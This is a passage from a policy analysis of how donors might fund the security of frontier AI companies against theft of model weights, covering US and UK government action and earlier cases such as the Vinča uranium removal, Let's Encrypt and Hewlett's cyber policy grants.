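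The schedule may also be too optimistic for the most ambitious part. The later study with Gekker, of which Nevo is a senior author, allows at least five years for SL5. Two or three years might be enough for the studies, the pilots and some of the research. RAND's 2026 design for centres that run finished models makes the pilots look more achievable than when Nevo wrote.

### What a donor can pay for

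Nevo's essay appeared on 11 August 2025 in IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for AI projects in science and security. No known grant specifically funded the collection. IFP names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its supporters, and says that nearly all its money is unrestricted.

Open Philanthropy's support is the best documented. In October 2021 it gave the Institute for Progress $2,215,000 to cover a year and a half, according to its *Institute for Progress* (2021). Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress General Support 2023* (2023) lists three more grants totalling $9,341,660 over three years, a period that probably included the collection's publication. Open Philanthropy's money therefore very likely helped to pay for the series, though the grants came from its innovation policy programme,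 not its work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy was also a major donor to RAND, Nevo's employer.

IFP accepts no donations from companies, which matters because AI companies would benefit most from the data centres. But it still has a link to the industry through Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, who sits on the advisory panel for its next round of proposals.

#### Cheap proposals and expensive programmes

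Authors in the next round receive $10,000 for each published plan. Developing one takes 8 to 14 weeks. If editing and expert advice cost another $15,000, a finished plan costs $25,000, and it would have to raise the chance of a $20 billion programme by only

$25,000 / $20,000,000,000 = 1 in 800,000

to move as much money as it cost.

This calculation overstates the value of the donation, because taxpayers pay for the programme and could have used the money elsewhere. The relevant figure is the benefit minus the cost. If a $20 billion centre produced $22 billion of benefits, the plan would need to raise the centre's chances by 1 in 80,000 to break even. If the centre produced only $15 billion, a donor who helped bring it about would have done harm. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which case applies.

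A donor could therefore achieve more by funding a feasibility study than by funding another essay. A team the size of the SL5 Task Force's staff could work on the study for a year for about $1.5 million. RAND's design already covers some of the engineering, so the team could work on prices, suitable sites and the legal powers an agency would need. The donation might displace government money, since the Energy Department could pay for such a study from its own budget. In that case, the donor might only be getting the study finished a year earlier.

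Outsiders can also do research to support a deterrence strategy. Gekker and colleagues suggest three projects: principles for matching a response to an attack, a review of existing legal powers, and an analysis of how rival states would interpret American threats. They think only government officials can lead the process that turns such research into policy. A donor can still pay for meetings between agencies and companies, or for fellowships that place a security engineer in the office that drafts the policy.

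#### What became of the essay

IFP lists the results of the collection in its call for more proposals. One essay inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation and a bill in Congress, and another led to a draft bill. For Nevo's essay, IFP reports only that he "is working on SL5 at RAND", though it had good reason to mention a government programme if the essay had led to one.

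The essay may still be useful later. IFP had the collection bound as a book and was sending copies to all 535 offices in Congress. IFP also put secure computing clusters for running frontier models on its list of wanted projects. The new round includes projects that can go ahead on philanthropic money alone. That change helps with designs and prototypes, but it can't produce the full-size data centres.

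### What the US government has done

#### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its *2025 AI Action Plan* in July 2025, about three weeks before Nevo's essay, so the published essay can't have caused it. In the plan, the administration tells the Defense and Homeland Security Departments, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to work with leading developers on protecting their AI from hackers and insiders. It also calls for technical standards for data centres that can resist attacks by the most capable states. Those centres are for military and intelligence use, so a company's own training runs would benefit only if the company adopted the same standards.

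The plan also proposes a centre for sharing information about AI threats. The law firm Wiley's summary, *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders*, places it within Homeland Security. The centre could pass warnings between companies that don't trust each other with their secrets.

The goal of resisting the most capable states is very close to RAND's definition of SL5, but the plan doesn't mention RAND's levels. It invites federally funded research centres to help with the standards. RAND runs several of these, so its staff could help at public expense. A donor who wants RAND to advise on the standards should first check whether the government is already paying it to do so.

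#### The defence act of December 2025

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (US Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop security rules for the AI the department acquires and put them into its contracts. The rules must cover theft, tampering, insider threats and supply chain risks. The strictest tier of rules must protect an AI system about as well as the government protects its own national security systems.

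The section covers model weights, source code and training methods, which include some algorithmic secrets. A company that sells the department the same model it sells to everyone else may have to protect that model's weights wherever it keeps them, though the drafters of the contract rules could interpret the section more narrowly. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

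A company can avoid these rules by giving up its defence contracts. OpenAI's 2025 contract with the department was worth up to $200 million. If complying with the strictest tier cost OpenAI $300 million, selling to the department would make sense only for the prestige or the prospect of larger orders. Procurement rules therefore work best when the government is a large customer, and it is still a small one for the leading AI companies.

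An early draft of the act included a partnership between government and industry to protect highly capable AI systems, according to GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no such partnership among the final act's cyber provisions. The only remnant seems to be an instruction to consult industry and universities through a partnership when writing the contract rules. If so, Congress dropped the part of the draft that most resembled state protection but kept the duties for contractors.

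In another section, the final act does order the NSA's director to write guidance for companies on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states. The NSA knows how such attacks work because it carries them out itself. But even with good guidance, each company would still have to secure its own systems, and any public version would have to leave out classified details.

Congress let the main law on voluntary sharing of cyber threat information between companies and the government expire in January 2026, according to an April report by the Congressional Research Service. Companies and agencies can still exchange warnings without it, but its expiry hinders the information-sharing centre in the Action Plan.

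Section 1513 names NIST's guides and the Defense Department's existing certification scheme as its starting points. It does not name any report that donors are known to have funded. One of its headings is "Security levels", and it applies the strictest rules to protection against the most capable attackers, as RAND does. These similarities are weak evidence of RAND's influence, since the department's certification scheme already had levels. No public evidence shows that a congressional fellow or a RAND briefing shaped the text, though either could have done so without leaving a public record.

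#### Standards and the 2026 accord

The clearest contact between donor-funded work and a government programme is still NIST's July 2026 workshop, where officials heard directly from the SL5 Task Force and RAND. But NIST did not cite the SL5 draft in its analysis that month.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check a company's defences against theft, but companies arrange all three measures themselves, and none of them provides the intelligence, vetting or deterrence that a company can't buy.

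### The British comparison

Britain has put more technical staff into a government body but given it a different job. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying and cyber defence agency.

The institute tests models before release and works with companies to improve their safety and security. Its published research areas include the use of AI in cyber attacks and the control of misaligned systems, but not the protection of model weights from theft. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ and already advises companies on defending themselves, would be the natural British body for that work. The institute doesn't cite any donor-funded study as a reason for its work, and it gives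 grants to outside researchers itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of less than half a per cent of the $20 billion figure used here for Nevo's data centres, yet it has persuaded leading companies to let it test models before release. A similar team could inspect a company's defences and pass on warnings from GCHQ without owning any buildings. A donor could pay to work out the team's legal basis and cost for much less than the price of the feasibility study. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be the obvious company to consult.

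## Earlier cases: nuclear material, web encryption and cyber policy

Most gifts aimed at AI companies' security are too recent to have known results, but donors have a longer record in other fields. Private money helped remove bomb-grade uranium from Yugoslavia in 2002, has helped provide websites with free encryption since 2015, and paid for a decade of training and research in cyber policy. Whether these results carry over to a frontier AI company depends on whether the owner wants the protection, whether anyone knows how to provide it, whether the job can be finished, and whether a capable opponent can adapt.

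### The uranium at Vinča

In 2002 the Vinča Institute of Nuclear Sciences, outside Belgrade, held 48 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 per cent. It was unused reactor fuel, and the institute had shut down its main reactor in 1984. A few armed guards protected it. The US government announced that the uranium was enough for two and a half bombs, which assumes a sophisticated design. It was barely enough for one bomb of the simpler design that terrorists would probably choose.

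In *Project Vinca*, Bleek (2003) reconstructed the removal from interviews with most of the parties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the charity that made the gift, supported his research, but he reports evidence that weakens NTI's account.

American officials had worried about the uranium since the mid-1990s. But Russia, which had supplied the fuel, wasn't ready to take it back, and the officials didn't want to give the Yugoslav leader Slobodan Milošević a bargaining chip. After he fell from power, Debra Cagan, a State Department official, saw a chance to have it removed. In return, the Yugoslavs wanted help with more than two tonnes of spent fuel in a pool at the same site. In July 2001 Cagan asked NTI for $5 million towards that clean-up and wanted an answer within a week. NTI, which the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn had founded that January, agreed.

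In February 2002 American negotiators offered $700,000 for the unused fuel. They had orders not to discuss a wider package and left after two days without an agreement. Days later NTI's Laura Holgate met the same Serbian minister and got an agreement in principle. On 22 August, 1,200 armed guards secured the road to Belgrade airport while two decoy convoys drove other routes, and an aircraft took the uranium to Russia. *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia* (Kerr, 2002) gives the same quantity and date.

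| Payer | Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Payment to the institute | $720,000 |
| State Department | Transport containers and flight | $467,000 |
| State Department | Separating the uranium from the fuel's aluminium | $912,000 |
| Energy Department | Diluting the uranium | About $400,000 |
| NTI | Spent fuel and closing the reactor | Up to $5 million |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The same clean-up | About $2 million |

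The American government's items come to about $2.5 million, though UPI (2002) reported nearly $3 million from the State Department. By either figure, the gift was larger than what the government spent on the removal itself, even though the Vinča case is often used as a model of small gifts that make large state operations possible. The states supplied things that NTI couldn't buy, such as diplomatic pressure, an armed escort and a Russian plant that would take the fuel.

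#### Whether the law stood in the way

NTI (2002) and a State Department fact sheet both said that the US government had no authority to pay for managing spent fuel. Within a year, however, officials told Bleek that the government could have paid. The State Department fund that covered most of the removal can be spent regardless of any other law. Officials had held back because the fund was small, because Congress might object to its paying for an environmental clean-up, and because they didn't want to look responsible for spent fuel. "Could the U.S. government have done this? Absolutely," one of them told Bleek, but thought it unlikely that the government would have managed it in the time available.

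The gift therefore probably overcame reluctance and delay rather than a firm legal bar. Turner had first asked why the government couldn't pay, which is the right question for a donor, but the answer NTI received was at best incomplete. If the law had forbidden the spending, NTI could have been confident that it wasn't displacing public money. But if the government was only reluctant, it might eventually have paid.

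Even so, the gift may have been worth the money for the time it saved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the US government would have provided the $5 million two years later, and that the chance of a theft was 1 in 200 a year. The gift then removed about a 1 in 100 chance of a theft, which was worth $5 million if a theft would have done more than $500 million of harm. Stolen uranium, if there were enough for a bomb, could easily do far more harm than that.

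Nunn believed the project would not have gone forward without NTI, and the deputy secretary of state called its efforts critical. Both had reasons to praise NTI, but the failed talks in February support their view. Money was never the only obstacle, though, and a gift like this works when most of the others have already gone. The same $5 million would have bought nothing in 1999, when Milošević was in power and Russia was unwilling. Even after NTI promised the money, the talks dragged on until July 2002, when American officials hinted that other aid depended on a deal and the embassy offered to organise a donors' conference for the clean-up.

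The Yugoslavs waited much longer for what they had been promised. A year after the flight, the IAEA had spent only about $500,000 of its own and NTI's money, and the donors' conference had not taken place. Inter Press Service later described about 8,000 radioactive rods still lying in dirty water behind rusty barbed wire, with several donor countries paying $10 million to remove them. The last of the fuel left more than six years after the first shipment. NTI's *Statement by Sam Nunn on Removal of All Highly Enriched Uranium* puts the highly enriched part of it at 13 kilograms. Given the delay, another government that receives such an offer might reasonably ask for the money first.

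The American government continued such removals without NTI. In September 2003 it paid to remove 14 kilograms of similar fuel from a reactor in Romania. That may mean Vinča set a useful precedent, or that officials could have managed without a donor once they cared enough.

#### What carries over to an AI company

Vinča's owner was willing to give up the uranium at a price because it had little use for it, but a frontier AI company uses its weights constantly and can't send them away. The remedy at Vinča was also obvious, and the danger from that batch of fuel ended once it had been flown out and the Russians had diluted it. An AI company will train another model next year, and a thief who fails this time can try a different route.

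Donors to AI security can still look for an obstacle that stops a willing agency and a willing company from working together. For example, an intelligence agency might want to warn a small supplier of data centre parts about a planned attack, but the supplier can't afford the secure room its engineers would need to hear the warning. A donor could pay for the room. Anthropic or OpenAI would build their own, so a donor should look for gaps like this among suppliers, auditors and nonprofits.

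NTI could also act unusually fast. Before opening, it had identified Vinča as a possible project. Its executive committee could approve the money by telephone. A foundation that takes six months to review a grant would have missed Cagan's deadline.

### Let's Encrypt

A web certificate is a file that proves to a browser that it has reached the real website. An organisation called a certificate authority checks that whoever asks for the certificate controls the site's address, then signs the file. The browser checks the signature and sets up an encrypted connection, known as HTTPS. Without HTTPS, anyone who controls part of the network between the browser and the website can read or change the page.

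Web encryption was about twenty years old in 2015, yet most page loads still didn't use it. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the price of certificates and the work involved. The five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one address. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, had to repeat the job every year or so, and frequently made mistakes. The Intercept (2014) also pointed out that an encrypted page can't include material from an unencrypted one, so some sites might have to change advertising networks before they could encrypt their pages.

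A low price alone didn't make web encryption widespread. StartCom, an Israeli-founded company, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011. Suppose a small site's owner values encryption at $50 a year, and installing a certificate takes two hours of work at $50 an hour. A $178 certificate then costs $278 in total, and a free one still costs $100, twice what encryption is worth to the owner. At these prices, the owner benefits only if the certificate is free and installs itself.

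Let's Encrypt issues encryption certificates to websites automatically. The website's software requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random string of characters. The software puts the string at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate if it finds the string there. The certificate expires after 90 days, and the software repeats the process before then. Hosting companies could therefore switch on encryption for millions of customers who had never heard of certificates.

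The early money came from Akamai and Cisco, two technology companies, and from Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights charity. In 2018 the nonprofit that runs the service spent about $3 million. Corporate sponsors supplied 83 per cent of its funding, grants and major gifts 14 per cent, and individuals 3 per cent. If income roughly matched spending, charitable donors other than the corporate sponsors gave about half a million dollars. By January 2019 the service's valid certificates covered 155 million web addresses, which put annual spending at about two cents per address.

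This is good evidence that a shared good can cost very little, but weaker evidence that such goods need philanthropy, since companies provided most of the money once there was a neutral body to receive it.

#### How much of the rise it caused

When the service opened to the public in December 2015, about 39.5 per cent of page loads were encrypted, according to figures from its director, Josh Aas, in eWeek. The share rose to about 46 per cent by August 2016 and to between 72 and 95 per cent, depending on the device, by 2019.

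Let's Encrypt can't have caused most of the early rise, because in July 2016 it supplied only about 2 per cent of the certificates on the million most popular sites. Its direct share of the later rise also looks small if one counts traffic. In early 2019 only 3.6 per cent of the encrypted connections that test users of the Firefox browser made relied on its certificates. If encrypted page loads rose from 40 to 80 per cent, and connections are a fair guide to page loads, Let's Encrypt accounted for at most

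0.036 × 80 ≈ 3 percentage points

of the 40-point increase. Most web traffic goes to large sites that could always afford a certificate. Of the long-popular sites that had moved to Let's Encrypt, three-quarters had previously used another issuer, so for them the free service mostly displaced a purchase.

Counting sites gives a very different result. Let's Encrypt protected 58 per cent of the web addresses that answered an encrypted request, more than all other issuers combined. Most of the sites that adopted it were new to encryption.

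Search engines and browsers also pushed sites to encrypt. Google announced in August 2014 that it would rank encrypted sites slightly higher. That gave large sites with marketing departments a reason to switch, but it can't have been enough for small sites, most of which still had no encryption when Let's Encrypt opened more than a year later. Browser warnings were probably a stronger incentive, because site owners don't want visitors to see their pages marked as insecure. Chrome and Firefox began to mark some unencrypted pages this way, and Chrome extended the warning to all of them in 2018.

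The warnings and the free certificates probably strengthened each other. Browser makers would have found it harder to put warnings on millions of hobby sites and small shops if a certificate had cost $178 a year. Let's Encrypt may have had a larger effect by making the warnings acceptable than by issuing certificates, though nobody seems to have measured this. The nearest equivalent in AI security would be free tools for meeting SL3, followed by a law requiring it.

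#### Why AI companies are harder to help

Website owners had no reason to resist modern encryption, since it barely slows a site down. At an AI company, the main drawback of strong security is that it slows research, and a free tool removes that drawback only if it makes secure work easier. A tool that automatically tests and signs researchers' code might do that, but a free background check wouldn't.

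Let's Encrypt also spread its costs over millions of sites, whereas a security tool for frontier AI companies might have only five users. If the tool costs $3 million, each company could easily pay its $600,000 share. Lack of money is therefore probably not the reason if such a tool doesn't exist. A tool that fifty small AI companies adopt may protect very few of the weights that a foreign intelligence service wants, just as Let's Encrypt protected most sites but little of the traffic.

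Aas and colleagues credit part of Let's Encrypt's success to websites being able to adopt it without waiting for anyone else. Another certificate authority, IdenTrust, vouched for Let's Encrypt, so existing browsers accepted its certificates from the start. A rival system called DANE needed browsers and websites to change together, and hardly any did. Secure AI chips face the same problem as DANE, because the chip maker, the data centre and the AI company all have to act. Software that one company can install by itself is less risky for a donor to fund.

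Attackers adapted to Let's Encrypt too. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, now use encryption, many with Let's Encrypt certificates. In 2018 a researcher found that one of the service's methods for checking who controlled an address was unsafe on many shared servers, and its engineers had to replace it. The service needs permanent staff, and had 13 in 2019. If a donor pays only for the first version of a security tool, attackers will soon learn to get around it.

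### Hewlett's ten years in cyber policy

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grantmaker, spent $163.6 million on its Cyber Initiative between 2014 and 2023. That would have covered 32 gifts the size of NTI's, or Let's Encrypt's 2018 budget for more than 50 years.

Hewlett wanted to create a field of people who understood both the technology and the policy of cybersecurity, rather than to secure any particular system. It thought that very few such people existed, and that governments and companies were already spending heavily on cybersecurity without a clear plan. The programme began with $15 million each for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. Later money went to think tanks, training for journalists, and four colleges that mainly serve minority students. Hewlett defined cyber policy broadly enough to include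 privacy, surveillance and internet governance, so only part of the money went to work on defence against hackers.

Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which Hewlett commissioned, is largely favourable. The field was stronger and better connected than in 2014. More students were enrolling in cyber programmes at the universities Hewlett had funded, other universities had started their own, and journalists were reporting on the subject more accurately.

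The evaluators also found weaknesses:

- Demand for graduates with expertise in cyber policy was still low.
- Technical and policy experts remained divided, despite some progress.
- It was unclear whether the think tanks could survive without Hewlett.
- Some interviewees thought that Hewlett's large early grants had discouraged other funders, who may have felt unnecessary.

The last of these is displacement among donors, which may explain part of the third. Hewlett planned its exit years ahead and helped grantees raise money elsewhere, but the field had developed with one dominant funder, so they had few others to turn to.

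The evaluation can't show how much of the improvement Hewlett caused. Its evidence comes largely from Hewlett's staff, grantees, consultants and fellow funders, and people who have received money from a foundation rarely criticize it harshly. Cyber attacks were also constantly in the news during those ten years, so universities and journalists would have paid more attention anyway. Informing Change does not estimate whether any company or agency became harder to break into. It concludes by celebrating the gains in the field "regardless of whether" they were due to the initiative, which gives future donors little guidance.

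The evaluators could have run a better test by picking perhaps twenty important decisions on cyber policy and asking the officials responsible whose work they had used. As the evaluators point out, secrecy would have hidden some of the answers, but even partial answers from people who had never received a Hewlett grant would have added a lot to the evaluation.

#### Training people for a problem that keeps changing

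Field building suits some features of AI security better than the approaches in the other two cases do. It doesn't require a known remedy, which matters at a frontier company because remedies for the strongest attackers are still uncertain, and experts can look for them. It also doesn't assume that the job will end, since trained people can respond when attackers change their methods.

Its weakness is that companies can ignore experts' advice, just as they can ignore a research report. The approach is also slow. A new university programme funded in 2027 would produce its first graduates in 2031 if hiring staff took two years and the course lasted another two. That is too late for the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029, so a donor in a hurry would do better to retrain experienced people.

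### The new $100 million programme

Hewlett returned to the area on 16 July 2026, when it announced the Emerging Technology and Security Initiative at the Aspen Security Forum. The initiative aims to give $100 million through 2031. That is about $20 million a year, slightly more than the Cyber Initiative spent, but it covers AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Eli Sugarman, who once directed the Cyber Initiative, is leading the new initiative at the start.

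Hewlett Foundation (2026) lists three priorities, none of which mentions the security of AI companies or the theft of model weights. The first is to defend critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems, hospitals and the information ecosystem, against attacks that use AI. The programme therefore treats AI mainly as a tool for attackers rather than something they might steal.

The second priority is to reduce the security risks of new technologies. This could cover stolen weights, but Hewlett plans to begin with biotechnology and quantum computing. The third is to help American states, allied governments and others write rules for emerging technologies. A proposal to help Illinois decide what its AI auditors should check would fit this priority well, even if Hewlett didn't have it in mind.

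The money will go to universities, think tanks and other independent institutions. Hewlett wants to work with technology companies on shared priorities, but it didn't offer them grants in its announcement, so there is little risk that the money will directly displace their security budgets. Its exploratory grants include some to Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security. Most of the $100 million has yet to be awarded, so groups that work on the security of model weights have reason to apply. It also makes sense for other donors to ask Hewlett about its plans before assuming it will cover the subject.
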